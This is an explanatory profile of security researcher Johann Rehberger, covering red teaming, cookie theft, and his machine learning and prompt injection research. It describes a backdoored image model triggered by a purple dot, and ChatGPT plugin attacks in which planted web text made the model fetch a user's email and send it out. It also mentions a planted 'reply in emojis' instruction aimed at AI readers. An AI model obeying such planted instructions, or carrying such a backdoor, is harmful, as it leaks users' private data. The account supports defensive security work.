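# Johann Rehberger: from Microsoft red teaming to AI security research

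## What jobs has Johann Rehberger held, and what does a red team do?

Johann Rehberger is a security engineer who has spent much of his career attacking his employers' systems with their permission. He led a team that did this work in Microsoft's cloud database business, built another at Uber, and then became Red Team Director at the video game publisher Electronic Arts (EA). He became more widely known for repeatedly demonstrating that AI products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google would follow instructions planted by a stranger in a web page, an email or a document. He publishes this work under the name wunderwuzzi on his blog, *Embrace The Red*, which he was still updating in March 2026.

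### Terms

A small online shop can illustrate the vocabulary of his trade. A customer's browser sends an order to the shop's web server, which writes it to a database that also holds names, addresses and past purchases. A *threat model* is a structured account of how data moves through a system and what could go wrong at each step. For the shop, it could be a sketch of the browser, server and database as boxes joined by arrows, with possible problems listed beside each arrow. The arrow from browser to server crosses a *trust boundary*, a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The shop controls its server, but anyone can type into the browser. If the server passes that text along unchecked, the database may treat part of it as a command and return other customers' records. Security engineers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language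 that programs use to query databases.

Rehberger has used diagrams of this kind since early in his career. In Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory* (2025), an episode of the SecureTalk podcast, he explained that he looks at where data crosses a trust boundary because security problems can arise there. He does not insist on a formal method, as long as people draw the data flow, even just on a whiteboard, and then brainstorm about what can go wrong. He also considers code review critical. This can include static analysis, which inspects a program automatically without running it.

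A *penetration test* is an authorised search for exploitable flaws in a defined system. The shop might give testers a week to find as many flaws as they can in its new checkout page. A *red team* attacks its own organisation, with permission, to test how well it prevents and detects real attacks. Its objective might be to copy the shop's customer list, and it would try any promising route, such as the checkout page, a forgotten server or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. The shop's defenders, called the blue team, would usually not know about the exercise, so it would test their alertness as well as the software.

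A *large language model* (LLM) is trained on text to produce text, and is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, if the shop added a chatbot that reads customer reviews, an attacker could write a review that contains instructions for the chatbot.

### A red team's work

Companies use the terms "red team" and "offensive security team" loosely. In the 2020 Embrace The Red blog post *What does an offensive security team actually do?*, Rehberger declined to give an official definition of red teaming and described such teams by the services they provide to the rest of the company. Their customers are engineers, employees, business groups and the blue team.

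Much of the list is advisory. The team can help with threat models while a system is still being designed. Rehberger considered this one of the biggest benefits of having an in-house offensive team, though he conceded that some such teams might see it as a departure from their mission. Engineers also ask the team to assess new features, which he noted some people would call the classical penetration test. Between assignments, the team looks for new kinds of vulnerability and builds its own tools. If a real intruder gets in, the team can advise responders on what the intruder is probably after and may do next.

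Rehberger called covert operations the fun part. The team sets objectives and leadership approves them, but the people being tested get no warning. A mature team can imitate a known group of hackers or try to get into a building. It cannot be fully realistic, however, because real attackers break the law, while a red team must follow both the law and company policy. For scenarios the team cannot carry out, Rehberger recommended a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through the attack on paper. This also lets senior management and the board take part.

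Red teaming also has a cooperative form, called purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. They run an attack, check whether it set off an alert, fix the detection if it did not, and repeat the attack until they can measure an improvement. Rehberger rated this among the most effective ways to strengthen defences quickly. He still wanted some covert operations, because a company that only practises cooperatively cannot check whether the improvements hold against an attacker who shares nothing. He thought such a company had more reason to bring in an outside red team.

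### Microsoft

Rehberger gave the fullest account of his career in the SecureTalk interview. He started as a development consultant at Microsoft Austria, where he worked on web applications and databases, then moved to the company's headquarters in Redmond to join the database division. Microsoft was running several internal security drives around that time, and he was doing code reviews. He rated himself an "okay developer" who wrote code slowly because he kept thinking about corner cases and what could go wrong. That habit helped him spot problems quickly in other people's code, and the security team noticed and asked him to join.

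He then went from developer to tester to penetration test lead, and began leading a red team when the business moved to the cloud. As he remembered it, the security problems of those years first involved web applications and Internet Explorer inside large companies, then Web 2.0, and then the cloud. One concern in the cloud was the hypervisor, the software that keeps different customers' virtual machines separate on a shared physical computer. He gave no dates for these roles or problems.

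The red team belonged to Azure Data, the part of Microsoft's cloud that stores and processes customers' data. In a Strike Graph recording, Rehberger said the platform included Azure SQL Database, which customers rent instead of running their own database, and Azure Data Lake, which stores very large collections of raw data. At that time it also included Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and running models. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist who had also worked in Azure Data, listed SQL Server, Cosmos DB, PostgreSQL and MySQL as well as Azure SQL Database on Microsoft's security podcast, The BlueHat Podcast (2024). Howard was speaking some years after Rehberger left, so the two lists may describe different periods.

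An attack on such a platform puts far more at risk than an attack on one shop, because thousands of businesses may keep their records on it. Information security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, known as the CIA triad. An intruder on a shared database service could read a hospital's patient files, quietly change the figures in a company's accounts, or shut down every application that depends on the service. A cloud provider has most reason to fear a break in the separation between customers, because an attacker could then open an ordinary account and use it to reach everyone else's data. Azure Machine Learning added training data and finished models to what an attacker might steal or tamper with. Rehberger was therefore responsible for testing the security of a platform that included machine learning well before he studied how the models work.

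By the mid-2010s, Microsoft had an established practice of attacking its own cloud. Microsoft's post *Red Teaming* (November 2014) described a Red Team of specialists and a strategy called "Assume Breach", which means planning on the assumption that some attacker will get in. The post covered the company's enterprise cloud in general, whereas Rehberger's team served one division.

Sources use different names for that team. Packt, the publisher of Rehberger's 2020 book, wrote that he established a "penetration test team" in Azure Data. CCC's *Speaker Profile*, which the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published for its December 2025 congress, calls it a "Red Team". The SecureTalk host called it an "offensive security team". All three say that Rehberger founded the team and led the programme as Principal Security Engineering Manager, so they are almost certainly describing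 the same one.

Rehberger himself has used both terms. He told SecureTalk that he was a penetration test lead first and a red team leader afterwards, which suggests that the work broadened as the team matured. *Cybersecurity Attacks* (Rehberger, 2020) has "Red Team Strategies" in its title and a subtitle describing it as a guide to building a penetration testing programme. The term "red team" may slightly overstate what the team did in its early years, but none of these accounts describes an actual operation at Microsoft, so it is hard to judge how much of the early work was red teaming in the strict, covert sense.

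### Uber, a startup and Electronic Arts

After Microsoft, he built and led a red team at Uber, the ride-hailing company. His title was Security Engineering Manager, according to *Johann Rehberger*, his entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff. The biography in his book, which Packt published in March 2020, describes the Uber job as recent but already over, so he had left both companies by then. There is no firm date for his move from Microsoft to Uber.

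Packt says he then worked as "an independent security and software engineer". In the interview, he described this period a little differently, as time off during which he helped get a startup going. He enjoyed the energy and thought people learn a lot quickly in such companies. He did not name the startup. The Org lists him as an adviser to DevZero, which makes cloud development environments. That may be the same company, but this is a guess.

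He then returned to security full time as Red Team Director at Electronic Arts. The Org, a directory, dates the appointment to November 2021, without confirmation from EA or Rehberger. The date is plausible because Packt's biography of March 2020 has him working for himself, and The BlueHat Podcast's *Johann Rehberger on Researching AI & LLM Attacks* (2024) introduced him as EA's Red Team director in December 2024. If the date is right, he spent at least twenty months between large employers.

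In an undated advertisement for a "Red Team Director", EA described a technical leadership role in a company of more than 20,000 people at 38 or more sites. The director would do "classic" red team work and penetration testing, and would also help build a programme for securing applications across the company, with an emphasis on automation. The advertisement may have been for a different opening from the one Rehberger filled, but the title matches, and the mix of covert attack and engineering support resembles the kind of team he had described in 2020.

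He also owns a company, WUNDERWUZZI, LLC. The Org lists him as its Owner and Chief Hacking Officer since 2014, so it was probably founded while he was at Microsoft. The directory is again the only source for the date, and its entry doesn't describe the company's business.

He holds a master's degree in computer security from the University of Liverpool. The Org also lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Derby and an engineering degree in electronic data processing and organisation. He taught ethical hacking, which means breaking into systems with the owner's consent, at the University of Washington in Seattle. Packt described this teaching in the past tense in 2020, so it dates from earlier in his career.

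### In what sense his research is independent

Packt's description of Rehberger's work as independent was out of date by April 2025, when Strike Graph published the SecureTalk episode. The host introduced him as Red Team Director at EA, but also said that he "currently operates as an independent security and software engineer". That wording is so close to Packt's that the host, or whoever supplied the introduction, very probably took it from the old biography. A few minutes into the conversation, Rehberger himself gave EA as his current job.

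It is accurate in another sense. In December 2024, the month the BlueHat hosts introduced him as EA's red team director, Rehberger published a paper on prompt injection. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) gave embracethered.com as his affiliation and did not mention EA. It collects flaws that he had found in other companies' products, reported to those companies and documented on his blog. A red team, by contrast, tests its own employer, and its findings normally stay inside the company. CCC also separated the two activities, presenting him as an active security researcher "in addition to his industry roles".

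So "independent" can mean that he publishes AI research under his own name, separately from his work for EA, and does not work for the AI companies whose products he tests. In these accounts, he has not discussed how he divides his time or what EA has agreed to.

His position in 2026 is less certain. The latest dated statement that he "currently serves" as Red Team Director at EA is in the congress profile of December 2025. In April 2026, Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* posted a talk that Rehberger had given in March at a conference for AI security practitioners, and credited it to "Johann Rehberger, Red Team Director" without naming a company. Stanford (2026) listed him as a keynote speaker from "Embrace The Red" in the programme of a conference held from 23 to 25 June. He may have changed jobs, or he may have left out his employer from habit, since he signed his 2024 paper with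 the blog's address while working for EA.

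## What did he publish before he turned to AI?

Before he took up AI, Rehberger wrote about breaking into ordinary computer systems and about managing the teams that do it. He published most of this on his blog, *Embrace The Red*, and in a 2020 book.

Rehberger's handle, "Wunderwuzzi", is an Austrian word for a person of many talents. *Tausendsassa*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's column on quirky words, gives it as the Austrian version of "Tausendsassa", which Wiktionary translates as a jack of all trades or a daredevil. Rehberger started his career in Austria, which may explain the dialect. In November 2024 the cloud security company Wiz promised the story behind the name in a podcast episode, *Red Team Tactics with EA's Johann Rehberger*, but its advertisement did not include his reason for choosing it.

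The oldest post on wunderwuzzi's list dates from 16 December 2018 and stayed relevant the longest. Over the next year and a half he wrote about phishing, password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) and hunting for credentials that people had left in files. One such hunt earned him $3,000 from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in May 2020.

### Pass the cookie

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so that the site can recognise the user. Many companies also require a second factor at login, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. But the site checks the password and the code only once, before it issues the cookie, so it treats anyone who later presents the cookie as having passed both checks.

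In Embrace The Red's *Pass the Cookie and Pivot to the Clouds*, Rehberger described what an attacker can do with a stolen session cookie. Suppose an employee manages an online shop's cloud servers from a laptop, and an attacker infects that laptop with malware. The attacker copies the session cookie, loads it into a browser on another machine, and is logged in to the shop's cloud account as the employee. The "pivot" is this move from the infected laptop to the cloud servers. Many cookies stay valid long after the user has stopped using the site. Rehberger concluded that the cookie is "still a single factor", however many factors the login required. In Packt's *Understanding the Pass the Cookie technique*, an extract from his book, he wrote that cookies are at times "even more powerful than passwords".

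The attack only works once the intruder has got hold of a cookie, which in his example means compromising the laptop first. Keeping software up to date helps to prevent that. Rehberger assumed that some laptops would fall anyway, so most of his advice was about limiting the damage:

- Users can delete cookies regularly and visit the most sensitive sites from a separate machine.
- A site can ask for further proof of identity before a sensitive operation, or require a certificate on the user's device, which makes a copied cookie harder to use elsewhere.
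- Defenders can watch for programs that read the browser's memory and for logins from unusual places or at unusual times. They can also rehearse the attack, with permission, to see whether anyone notices.

Deleting cookies is the weakest of these measures. It leaves less for a future intruder to find, but it doesn't disable a copy that an attacker already has. To do that, the service has to cancel the session.

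### From a blog post to MITRE ATT&CK

Rehberger presented the technique in a short talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress that December. Embrace The Red's index of early posts lists an article about it for the hacker magazine *2600*. The technique reached a much wider professional audience through ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a technique, lists known cases and suggests defences. Security teams use the catalogue to work out which attacks they could detect.

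In October 2019 MITRE extended ATT&CK to cloud services, adding or updating 36 techniques. Few companies had published accounts of cloud break-ins, so MITRE relied on outside experts. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) reports that almost 100% of the technique ideas came from the community. That gave people like Rehberger unusual influence over this part of the catalogue. He announced the change on his blog three days after the release.

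Two MITRE entries credit him as a contributor. *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019) covers the theft and cites his 2018 post as its first reference. *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) covers using the stolen cookie, and also credits Jack Burns of the software company HubSpot. The 2020 entry replaced an earlier one on using the cookie. The security company Tripwire listed both cookie techniques in the October 2019 release.

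Rehberger's contribution was to explain clearly what cookie theft, an already known technique, meant for companies that had moved to the cloud and relied on a second login factor for protection. In his post, he classed it as session hijacking, an established term, and pointed readers to existing tools. MITRE's references include a July 2018 article on Evilginx 2, a tool that captures cookies by placing a fake login page between the user and the real site.

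In January 2021, about two years after Rehberger's post, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the name "pass-the-cookie" in *Strengthening Security Configurations to Defend Against Attackers Targeting Cloud Services*, a report based on several break-ins it had helped to investigate. In one case, intruders had logged in to an account that had multi-factor authentication. CISA believed they "may have used browser cookies" to get past it, as Rehberger had described, and referred readers to the ATT&CK entry. The intruders had also tried to guess passwords, but failed, partly because of the second factor. CISA advised companies to know when and how to cancel sessions as well as reset passwords.

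CISA was careful not to link those break-ins to the SolarWinds campaign, in which the group APT29 compromised many organisations through a software supplier. MITRE has firmer evidence for that campaign, recording that APT29 copied targeted users' browser profiles to get their cookies, then used stolen cookies to reach cloud resources. By November 2026, MITRE's entry on cookie theft listed 30 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware. These cases support Rehberger's judgement that defenders should take the technique seriously, though they don't show that the attackers learned it from him, since criminals were stealing cookies before he wrote about it.

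MITRE has also refined the advice and recommends hardware login keys, which defeat fake login pages by checking the site's address but would not stop malicious software from copying a cookie after a genuine login. Allowing logins only from company-managed devices addresses that problem better. Shorter-lived cookies also help, because a thief has to steal new ones more often and risks getting caught each time. In *Web Session Cookie*, MITRE now describes the same technique for AI applications, where a stolen cookie lets an attacker in as another user.

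### The book and "homefield advantage"

Rehberger's *Cybersecurity Attacks: Red Team Strategies* has 524 pages and twelve chapters. The first four, under the heading "Embracing the Red", explain how to set up, manage and measure an offensive security team. The other eight cover techniques, including mapping a company's systems and searching them for credentials. Three of them are largely about defence, covering how to protect the testers, set traps and learn the blue team's methods. Packt's description mentions enhancing "existing skills", so the book seems to be meant more for working testers and their managers than for beginners.

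Its central argument is in the subtitle, which describes a testing programme "having homefield advantage". Rehberger had set this out in August 2019 in Embrace The Red's *Cybersecurity*. A sports team playing at home knows the ground, and a company's defenders should likewise know their own network better than any intruder. They can talk to the engineers who built it, practise on it and repair it, while an intruder has to learn about it without being noticed.

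He thought many companies wasted the advantage because their testers worked apart from everyone else and handed over a long report at the end, while the flaws stayed unfixed. He preferred purple teaming that included the engineers, and had led such exercises with more than 30 participants. He also wanted testers, defenders and engineers to share a searchable record of the company's systems, weaknesses and known threats, and two chapters of the book cover how to build one.

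In the chapter on managing a team, under *Leveraging homefield advantage*, he suggested that after an operation the red team should sometimes hand over its own computers for the blue team to examine, which is more cooperation than many testers would like. When he did this himself, he learned that a skilled investigator could recover fragments of what had been on his screen during past remote sessions. He also told red team leaders to count it as their own failure if the same technique kept working for a long time, because it meant they had not persuaded anyone to fix the problem.

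The argument is persuasive as advice, but less accurate as a description of most companies. A large company may have forgotten servers, undocumented connections and systems that came with an acquisition, and an intruder who spends weeks exploring one corner of the network may come to know it better than the company does. Defenders have to build their advantage, which is presumably why Rehberger gave so much space to mapping. The map also creates a risk, since a searchable list of a company's weaknesses would be very useful to an intruder who stole it. Rehberger saw part of this problem. He warned that testers collect so much sensitive information that they become likely targets, and he wanted the blue team to monitor them closely.

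Familiarity can also make people complacent. Rehberger called groupthink the "big caveat" to prolonged purple teaming. He recommended bringing in outsiders and hiring testers from different backgrounds.

The book already had a short section on attacking artificial intelligence and machine learning. Rehberger separated tricks that make an algorithm give the wrong answer, such as causing a self-driving car to misread its lane, from ordinary security flaws in the computers that run the algorithm. He thought both mattered, and expected AI to change society fundamentally over the following decade. The section follows an example about telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, because in both cases an attacker can manipulate the result by feeding the system false data.

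### Three essays on managing a red team

In the summer of 2020 Rehberger wrote several posts on what a red team should measure and what it should test.

Companies commonly rank security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score of up to 10. In *Red Teaming and Monte Carlo Simulations*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger accepted CVSS as a good starting point for describing a flaw technically, but objected that the score gives little indication of what the flaw could cost a particular business. The scores also can't be added together, so two flaws rated 5.0 are not equivalent to one rated 10.0.

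He proposed using a method from Douglas Hubbard's book on measuring cybersecurity risk. For each threat, experts estimate the probability of it occurring in the next year and a range that they are 90% confident contains the loss. Hubbard suggests averaging the estimates of at least five experts. A computer then simulates the year many times. In each run, it uses those probabilities to decide at random which threats occur, draws a loss for each one that does, and adds up the losses. The share of runs in which the total passes a given amount is the estimated chance of losing that much. Rehberger's example system had roughly a 20% chance of losing $500,000 in a year.

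Probabilities can be combined in a way that scores cannot. Two independent threats with a 40% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one will occur and a 16% chance that both will. But if one stolen password would enable both attacks, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of both could be close to 40%. A simulation that treats them as independent would understate the risk of a very large loss. Rehberger did not discuss this, although he was applying the method to attack graphs, diagrams in which one step leads to another.

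The estimates are also guesses. Rehberger suggested using bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, as a rough lower limit on cost; Facebook had just paid a bounty of $20,000. But a bounty pays for information, and a flaw that nobody exploits may cost less than the reward. The method is probably most useful for making people state their assumptions in terms a finance director can challenge. He presented it as an experiment and conceded that analysing every flaw this way might be too detailed.

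Maturity models rate an organisation's processes, usually on five levels. In Embrace The Red's *Illusion of Control*, Rehberger adapted one for security testing. At level 1, a company finds flaws by chance or hears about them from customers. At level 2, it may commission a yearly penetration test, often to satisfy a regulation. By level 3, it has its own offensive team and accepts that it can't prevent every break-in, so it also invests in detection. Level 4 adds measurement, and level 5 adds automated testing against a catalogue of known attacks.

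He then added a sixth level. A company at level 5 has made its testing predictable, and the people who designed the process also judge whether it works. They may miss a new kind of attack because nothing in their process looks for it. His remedy was to set up an entirely new red team with no inside knowledge or inherited assumptions, on the theory that the company's existing view of its security is probably wrong in some important way.

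This is a good warning, but "level 6" is an odd name for it, because a company at level 2 can fool itself just as easily and would benefit from an outside test long before it reached the top level. The proposal also deliberately gives up the homefield advantage, which makes sense as an occasional check but not permanently. He gave no example of a company that had tried it.

Managers still need a way to tell whether a red team is any good. *You've Gained +2 Perception!*, a 2023 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, proposed a maturity model to help a team judge its own readiness and give leaders confidence in its findings. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends timing how long defenders take to detect an attack and then to contain it. Those figures are harder to skew than a rating of processes, but they cover only the attacks the red team thought to try,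 so Rehberger's objection applies to them too. In Packt's *Understanding the illusion of control*, another extract from the book, he advised using a model if it helps, but added "do not make the model its own goal".

The 2020 essay's web page now also contains an instruction, unrelated to the essay's argument, for any AI system reading it to announce a successful "AI injection" and reply only in emojis. It looks like a later addition and a harmless demonstration of prompt injection.

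**Red teaming for privacy.** Rehberger had been interested in privacy since his master's degree, when he built an app that encrypted Facebook posts so that only the intended readers, not Facebook, could read them. In *Motivated Intruder*, published on Embrace The Red, he argued that privacy violations often come from insiders, such as employees who have a legitimate reason to open a customer database and so don't need to hack it.

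Two of his tests use fictional records, so the red team doesn't need to touch real customer data. In one, the team signs up for the company's own service as a fictional customer, puts the same distinctive number in the name, address and other fields, and uses as many features as it can, including ones that cause errors. It then searches for that number in places that many employees can see, such as logs, shared mailboxes and data scientists' notebooks. If the number turns up, real customers' details are probably there too. In the other test, someone with approved access copies fictional records out of a live system to see whether the blue team notices.

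The tests take little effort, but a search for an exact number will miss data that a system has encoded or altered. It also cannot show whether someone could identify people in a supposedly anonymous dataset. Rehberger listed attempts to do so as a separate kind of operation, to run with data scientists, but did not elaborate in the post. His legal argument is weaker, because the passage he quoted from Article 32 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for regular testing of security measures but not for a red team.

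Large companies had reached similar ideas separately. According to IT World Canada's *Meta makes the case for creating a privacy red team*, Google began planning a privacy red team in 2012, though few American organisations had one a decade later. Meta had one by August 2022, when The Register's *Meta privacy red team lead* reported on a talk by its manager, Scott Tenaglia. He said that a security red team typically breaks through a network to reach the data, while his team was more interested in direct access through the product's ordinary interfaces. Rehberger's insider poses much the same problem, because an insider misuses legitimate access.

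## How did he move from traditional security to language models?

Rehberger told Strike Graph that he studied machine learning because he had used it without understanding it. Security products had long relied on trained models, he said, but he had never looked into how training works or what a model's weights are. Weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and that the model uses to turn an input into an answer. He felt he had done well as a red teamer and wanted to explore a field he knew little about, so he spent three or four months on books, videos and online courses, including those of Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning teacher. He wanted an intuition for how models work, and doubted he could explain everything perfectly.

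He gave no dates, but this period very probably fell between his jobs at Uber and Electronic Arts (EA). According to wunderwuzzi's list of posts on the subject, the first, "Getting the hang of machine learning", appeared on 1 September 2020. Three or four months of study before that would have started around May, after he left Uber and, if The Org is right, more than a year before he joined EA. The dates are approximate because he was still taking a course while he built his first system. His 2020 book already had a short section on attacking AI, so he was interested in the subject before he studied it properly.

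### Husky AI

That first system was Husky AI, a website where visitors upload a picture to learn whether it shows a husky. It resembles an app in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that can only tell hot dogs from everything else. Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks* calls Husky AI a "playground application" for learning about machine learning and attacking it. Rehberger wrote the post for readers who knew security testing but not machine learning, and explained each stage, from collecting and labelling pictures to training the model and putting it online.

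In Embrace The Red's *Husky AI*, he described collecting about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 of other things through Microsoft's Bing image search. His first and simplest model was right 62% of the time, which he thought was already good, although always answering "not a husky" would have been right about 70% of the time on pictures with that mix. He then built a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to pick out features. One of the features seemed to be pointed ears. Randomly rotating, zooming and flipping the training pictures gave the model more variety to learn from, and its accuracy rose to about 84%, which is modest for a classifier but good enough for a model he mainly wanted to attack.

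Once the site was online, he drew its data flows, as he would have for a database. Data crossed a trust boundary when strangers' pictures came in through the public website, when training pictures came from the internet, and when the finished model moved from his experiments to the live server. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* reports that Microsoft's threat modelling tool suggested 96 threats for this small website. Rehberger conceded that engineers often complain about the tool's noise, and used the list as a prompt for his own brainstorming.

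He sorted the threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. He thought people often forgot repudiation, which means denying that one did something. In Husky AI's case, someone could replace the model on the live server and then deny it, and he had no defence against that yet.

Other threats were less worrying. Husky AI did not learn from visitors' pictures, so nobody could corrupt it by uploading mislabelled ones. But it set no limit on how many pictures a visitor could submit, so an attacker could keep trying until one fooled the model.

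Rehberger's traditional method had found that attack easily enough, but STRIDE had no obvious category for it. He acknowledged the difficulty and chose "spoofing", but listed the attack under "tampering" in the appendix to the same post. Neither fits well, because the attacker does not have to impersonate anyone or change any stored data. They submit an ordinary picture through the normal interface, and the model gets it wrong even though the system is working as designed.

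### Model files that nobody checked

The first gap that struck him was a basic omission of a kind familiar to security engineers. A trained model is stored as a file, which a program loads when it starts. He told Strike Graph that the standard loading functions did not check whether anyone had altered the file, and that nobody seemed to be talking about signing model files.

In the instalment on backdoors in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger altered Husky AI's stored model so that it would classify any picture with a large purple dot in the corner as a husky. The change also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from the mid-80s to 71%, so a routine test would probably have exposed it. He had assumed that the attacker had no access to the original training pictures. An attacker who had them could probably have hidden the change better.

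He fixed this by computing a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The web server recomputes the hash before loading the model and stops if the two differ. An attacker then has to change both the model and the stored hash, which is harder and more likely to set off an alert.

Rehberger listed checking a stored hash under "signing", but a digital signature gives stronger protection. The owner signs the file with a secret key, which can be kept off the server, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who can overwrite every file in the model's storage still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Signing would not help if the attacker controlled the program doing the check, or if someone had corrupted the model before the owner signed it. Rehberger also recommended restricting access to the file,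 logging changes and regularly testing whether the live model still gave the same answers.

A tampered model file can do more than cause wrong predictions. Some model files can contain code that runs when a program loads them, which could let an attacker take over the computer. Rehberger covered this in August 2022 for Pickle, a Python file format. In May 2024 he returned to the original husky model in another instalment of Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* to look at tools for detecting such files.

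### The Machine Learning Attack Series

He published 17 Husky AI posts between 1 September and 26 November 2020, and has added five since. They cover how he built the site, its threat model, and the attacks. Some attacks fooled the model from outside, for example with slightly altered pictures or generated images of huskies. Others involved stealing or altering the model file. He also included a flaw he had found in the Python extension for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine.

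That autumn he took second place in a Microsoft competition to get malicious software past machine learning detectors, as he mentioned in Embrace The Red's *Grayhat Red Team Village talk about hacking a machine learning system*. He added digital signatures to the files, which can show who vouched for a file but not whether it is harmless.

*Machine Learning Attack Series*, an index he published as wunderwuzzi23, summarizes the posts. He wrote that there were many attacks specific to machine learning, but that many "typical" red team techniques also put these systems at risk. He expected weak access control and widely exposed credentials to help a red team reach its objectives. He did not rank the two kinds of attack, and one small website he had built himself would not have been enough evidence to do so. But his experiments show how they depend on each other. An attacker could fool the model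 with a picture using only the public website, but to steal or replace the model they first had to get into a computer that held it, for which a stolen password or key was enough.

### When he turned to language models

The posts listed under the "Red" tag on wunderwuzzi's blog give a rough measure of when his attention shifted.

| Year | Posts under the tag | About AI, judging by title |
|---|---|---|
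| 2020 | 39 | 16 |
| 2021 | 18 | 1 |
| 2022 | 15 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 |

The tag is missing from four of the Husky AI posts from September 2020, including the threat model, and from several of his later posts about ChatGPT. Adding the four would raise the 2020 count to 20 of 43, which doesn't change the pattern.

The figures show that Rehberger wrote about machine learning intensively for three months and then mostly went back to traditional subjects, rather than moving into AI gradually. In the autumn of 2021 he published six posts on misusing BPF, a feature that lets small programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system. Most of his 2022 posts were about passwords, logins and Linux. AI became his main subject only in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

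Rehberger's first post about a language model, *GPT-3 and Phishing Attacks*, was one of his two AI posts from 2022. Published on Embrace The Red in April, it discusses how criminals could use OpenAI's GPT-3 to write convincing fraudulent emails. At the end, Rehberger revealed that GPT-3 had written everything up to that point from a short prompt. He was impressed that it switched to American spelling when he asked. The advice was generic. The post treated the model as a tool for attackers, and he had not yet written about attacking the model itself.

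He did that a year later, after building a small command-line assistant and a small chatbot for the messaging service Discord. In *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, published on Embrace The Red in April 2023, he argued that developers should treat a language model's output as untrusted data. He wrote "Nothing new here" about the risk of SQL injection when a program puts a model's answer straight into a database query, and about the risk that an answer put into a web page could run as code in the reader's browser.

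Rehberger thought developers might have missed a risk specific to chat. Many chat applications automatically open any link that appears in a conversation, often to show a preview. An attacker who could influence a chatbot's answer could get it to produce a link containing private text from the conversation, and the application would send that text to the attacker's server when it fetched the preview, without anyone clicking the link. Rehberger recorded such automatic requests from Discord, Slack, Skype, Telegram, Signal and Microsoft Teams. He advised testing these connections, giving the bot as few permissions as possible, and having a person review anything risky. He was less confident in using a second model as a supervisor, because an attacker could manipulate that one too.

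### The ChatGPT findings of 2023

ChatGPT had a similar weakness. It could display images from other websites, and an image's address could carry text from the conversation to whoever ran the site. On 14 April 2023, Simon Willison (2023) credited the technique to Roman Samoilenko in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Samoilenko's version tricked users into pasting the attacker's instructions into ChatGPT. Rehberger had privately reported the image problem to OpenAI five days earlier, so he and Samoilenko probably found it independently.

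Plugins made the problem worse. These were add-ons from other companies that let ChatGPT read web pages, search for flights or open a user's email. With a browsing plugin, the attacker's instructions could arrive in a web page, so the user no longer had to paste anything. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, posted on 16 May, Rehberger showed that a malicious website could take control of a chat session and obtain its history.

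He had also noticed that text on a web page read by one plugin could make ChatGPT start another. The first time, ChatGPT began a harmless search for flights on Expedia. The plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services, was more dangerous because users could give it access to their email. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, published on Embrace The Red on 28 May, describes what happened when a user with the Zapier plugin asked ChatGPT to read a page Rehberger had prepared. ChatGPT followed the instructions on the page, fetched the user's latest email through Zapier and sent a summary to a server he controlled. This was possible because one plugin's output could trigger another plugin without the user's approval.

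Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Rehberger compared it with cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. He named the new version "cross plugin request forgery". In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called Rehberger's attack the first working demonstration he had seen of a plugin attack that stole private data.

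Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in to its service. A "yes" in the chat would have been unsafe, because the attacker's instructions could have told ChatGPT to supply it. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for all plugins. OpenAI added a rule to reject plugins that acted without confirmation, and in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* he wrote that he felt "slightly responsible" for it. But OpenAI did not seem to enforce the rule when it reviewed plugins. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used a login method that could let them act on a user's behalf, and when he sampled a few he found more with the same flaw. OpenAI later removed one of the vulnerable plugins, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

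### Reporting flaws to OpenAI

OpenAI was slower to deal with the image leak. Rehberger reported it on 9 April 2023. Two days later, OpenAI (2023) announced its first public bug bounty programme, with rewards of $200 to $20,000. The rules, as quoted by TechTarget, excluded problems with "the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had a further, directly verifiable effect on security. OpenAI marked his report "won't fix".

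Rehberger told Strike Graph that the programme closed many of his early reports as outside its policy, which left him no way to reach the engineers who would have understood them. He may have been simplifying, since at the end of 2023 he wrote that he had "lengthy discussions" with OpenAI that April. The decision is still hard to defend on the programme's own terms, because he had demonstrated a flaw that sends a user's conversation to a stranger, which is a verifiable effect on security.

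In September 2023 he followed up by sending OpenAI a draft post about a more powerful version of the attack, but got only an automated reply, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. In *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, on the same blog, he thanked Microsoft, Anthropic and Zapier for fixing the flaws he had reported, and hoped their example would inspire OpenAI.

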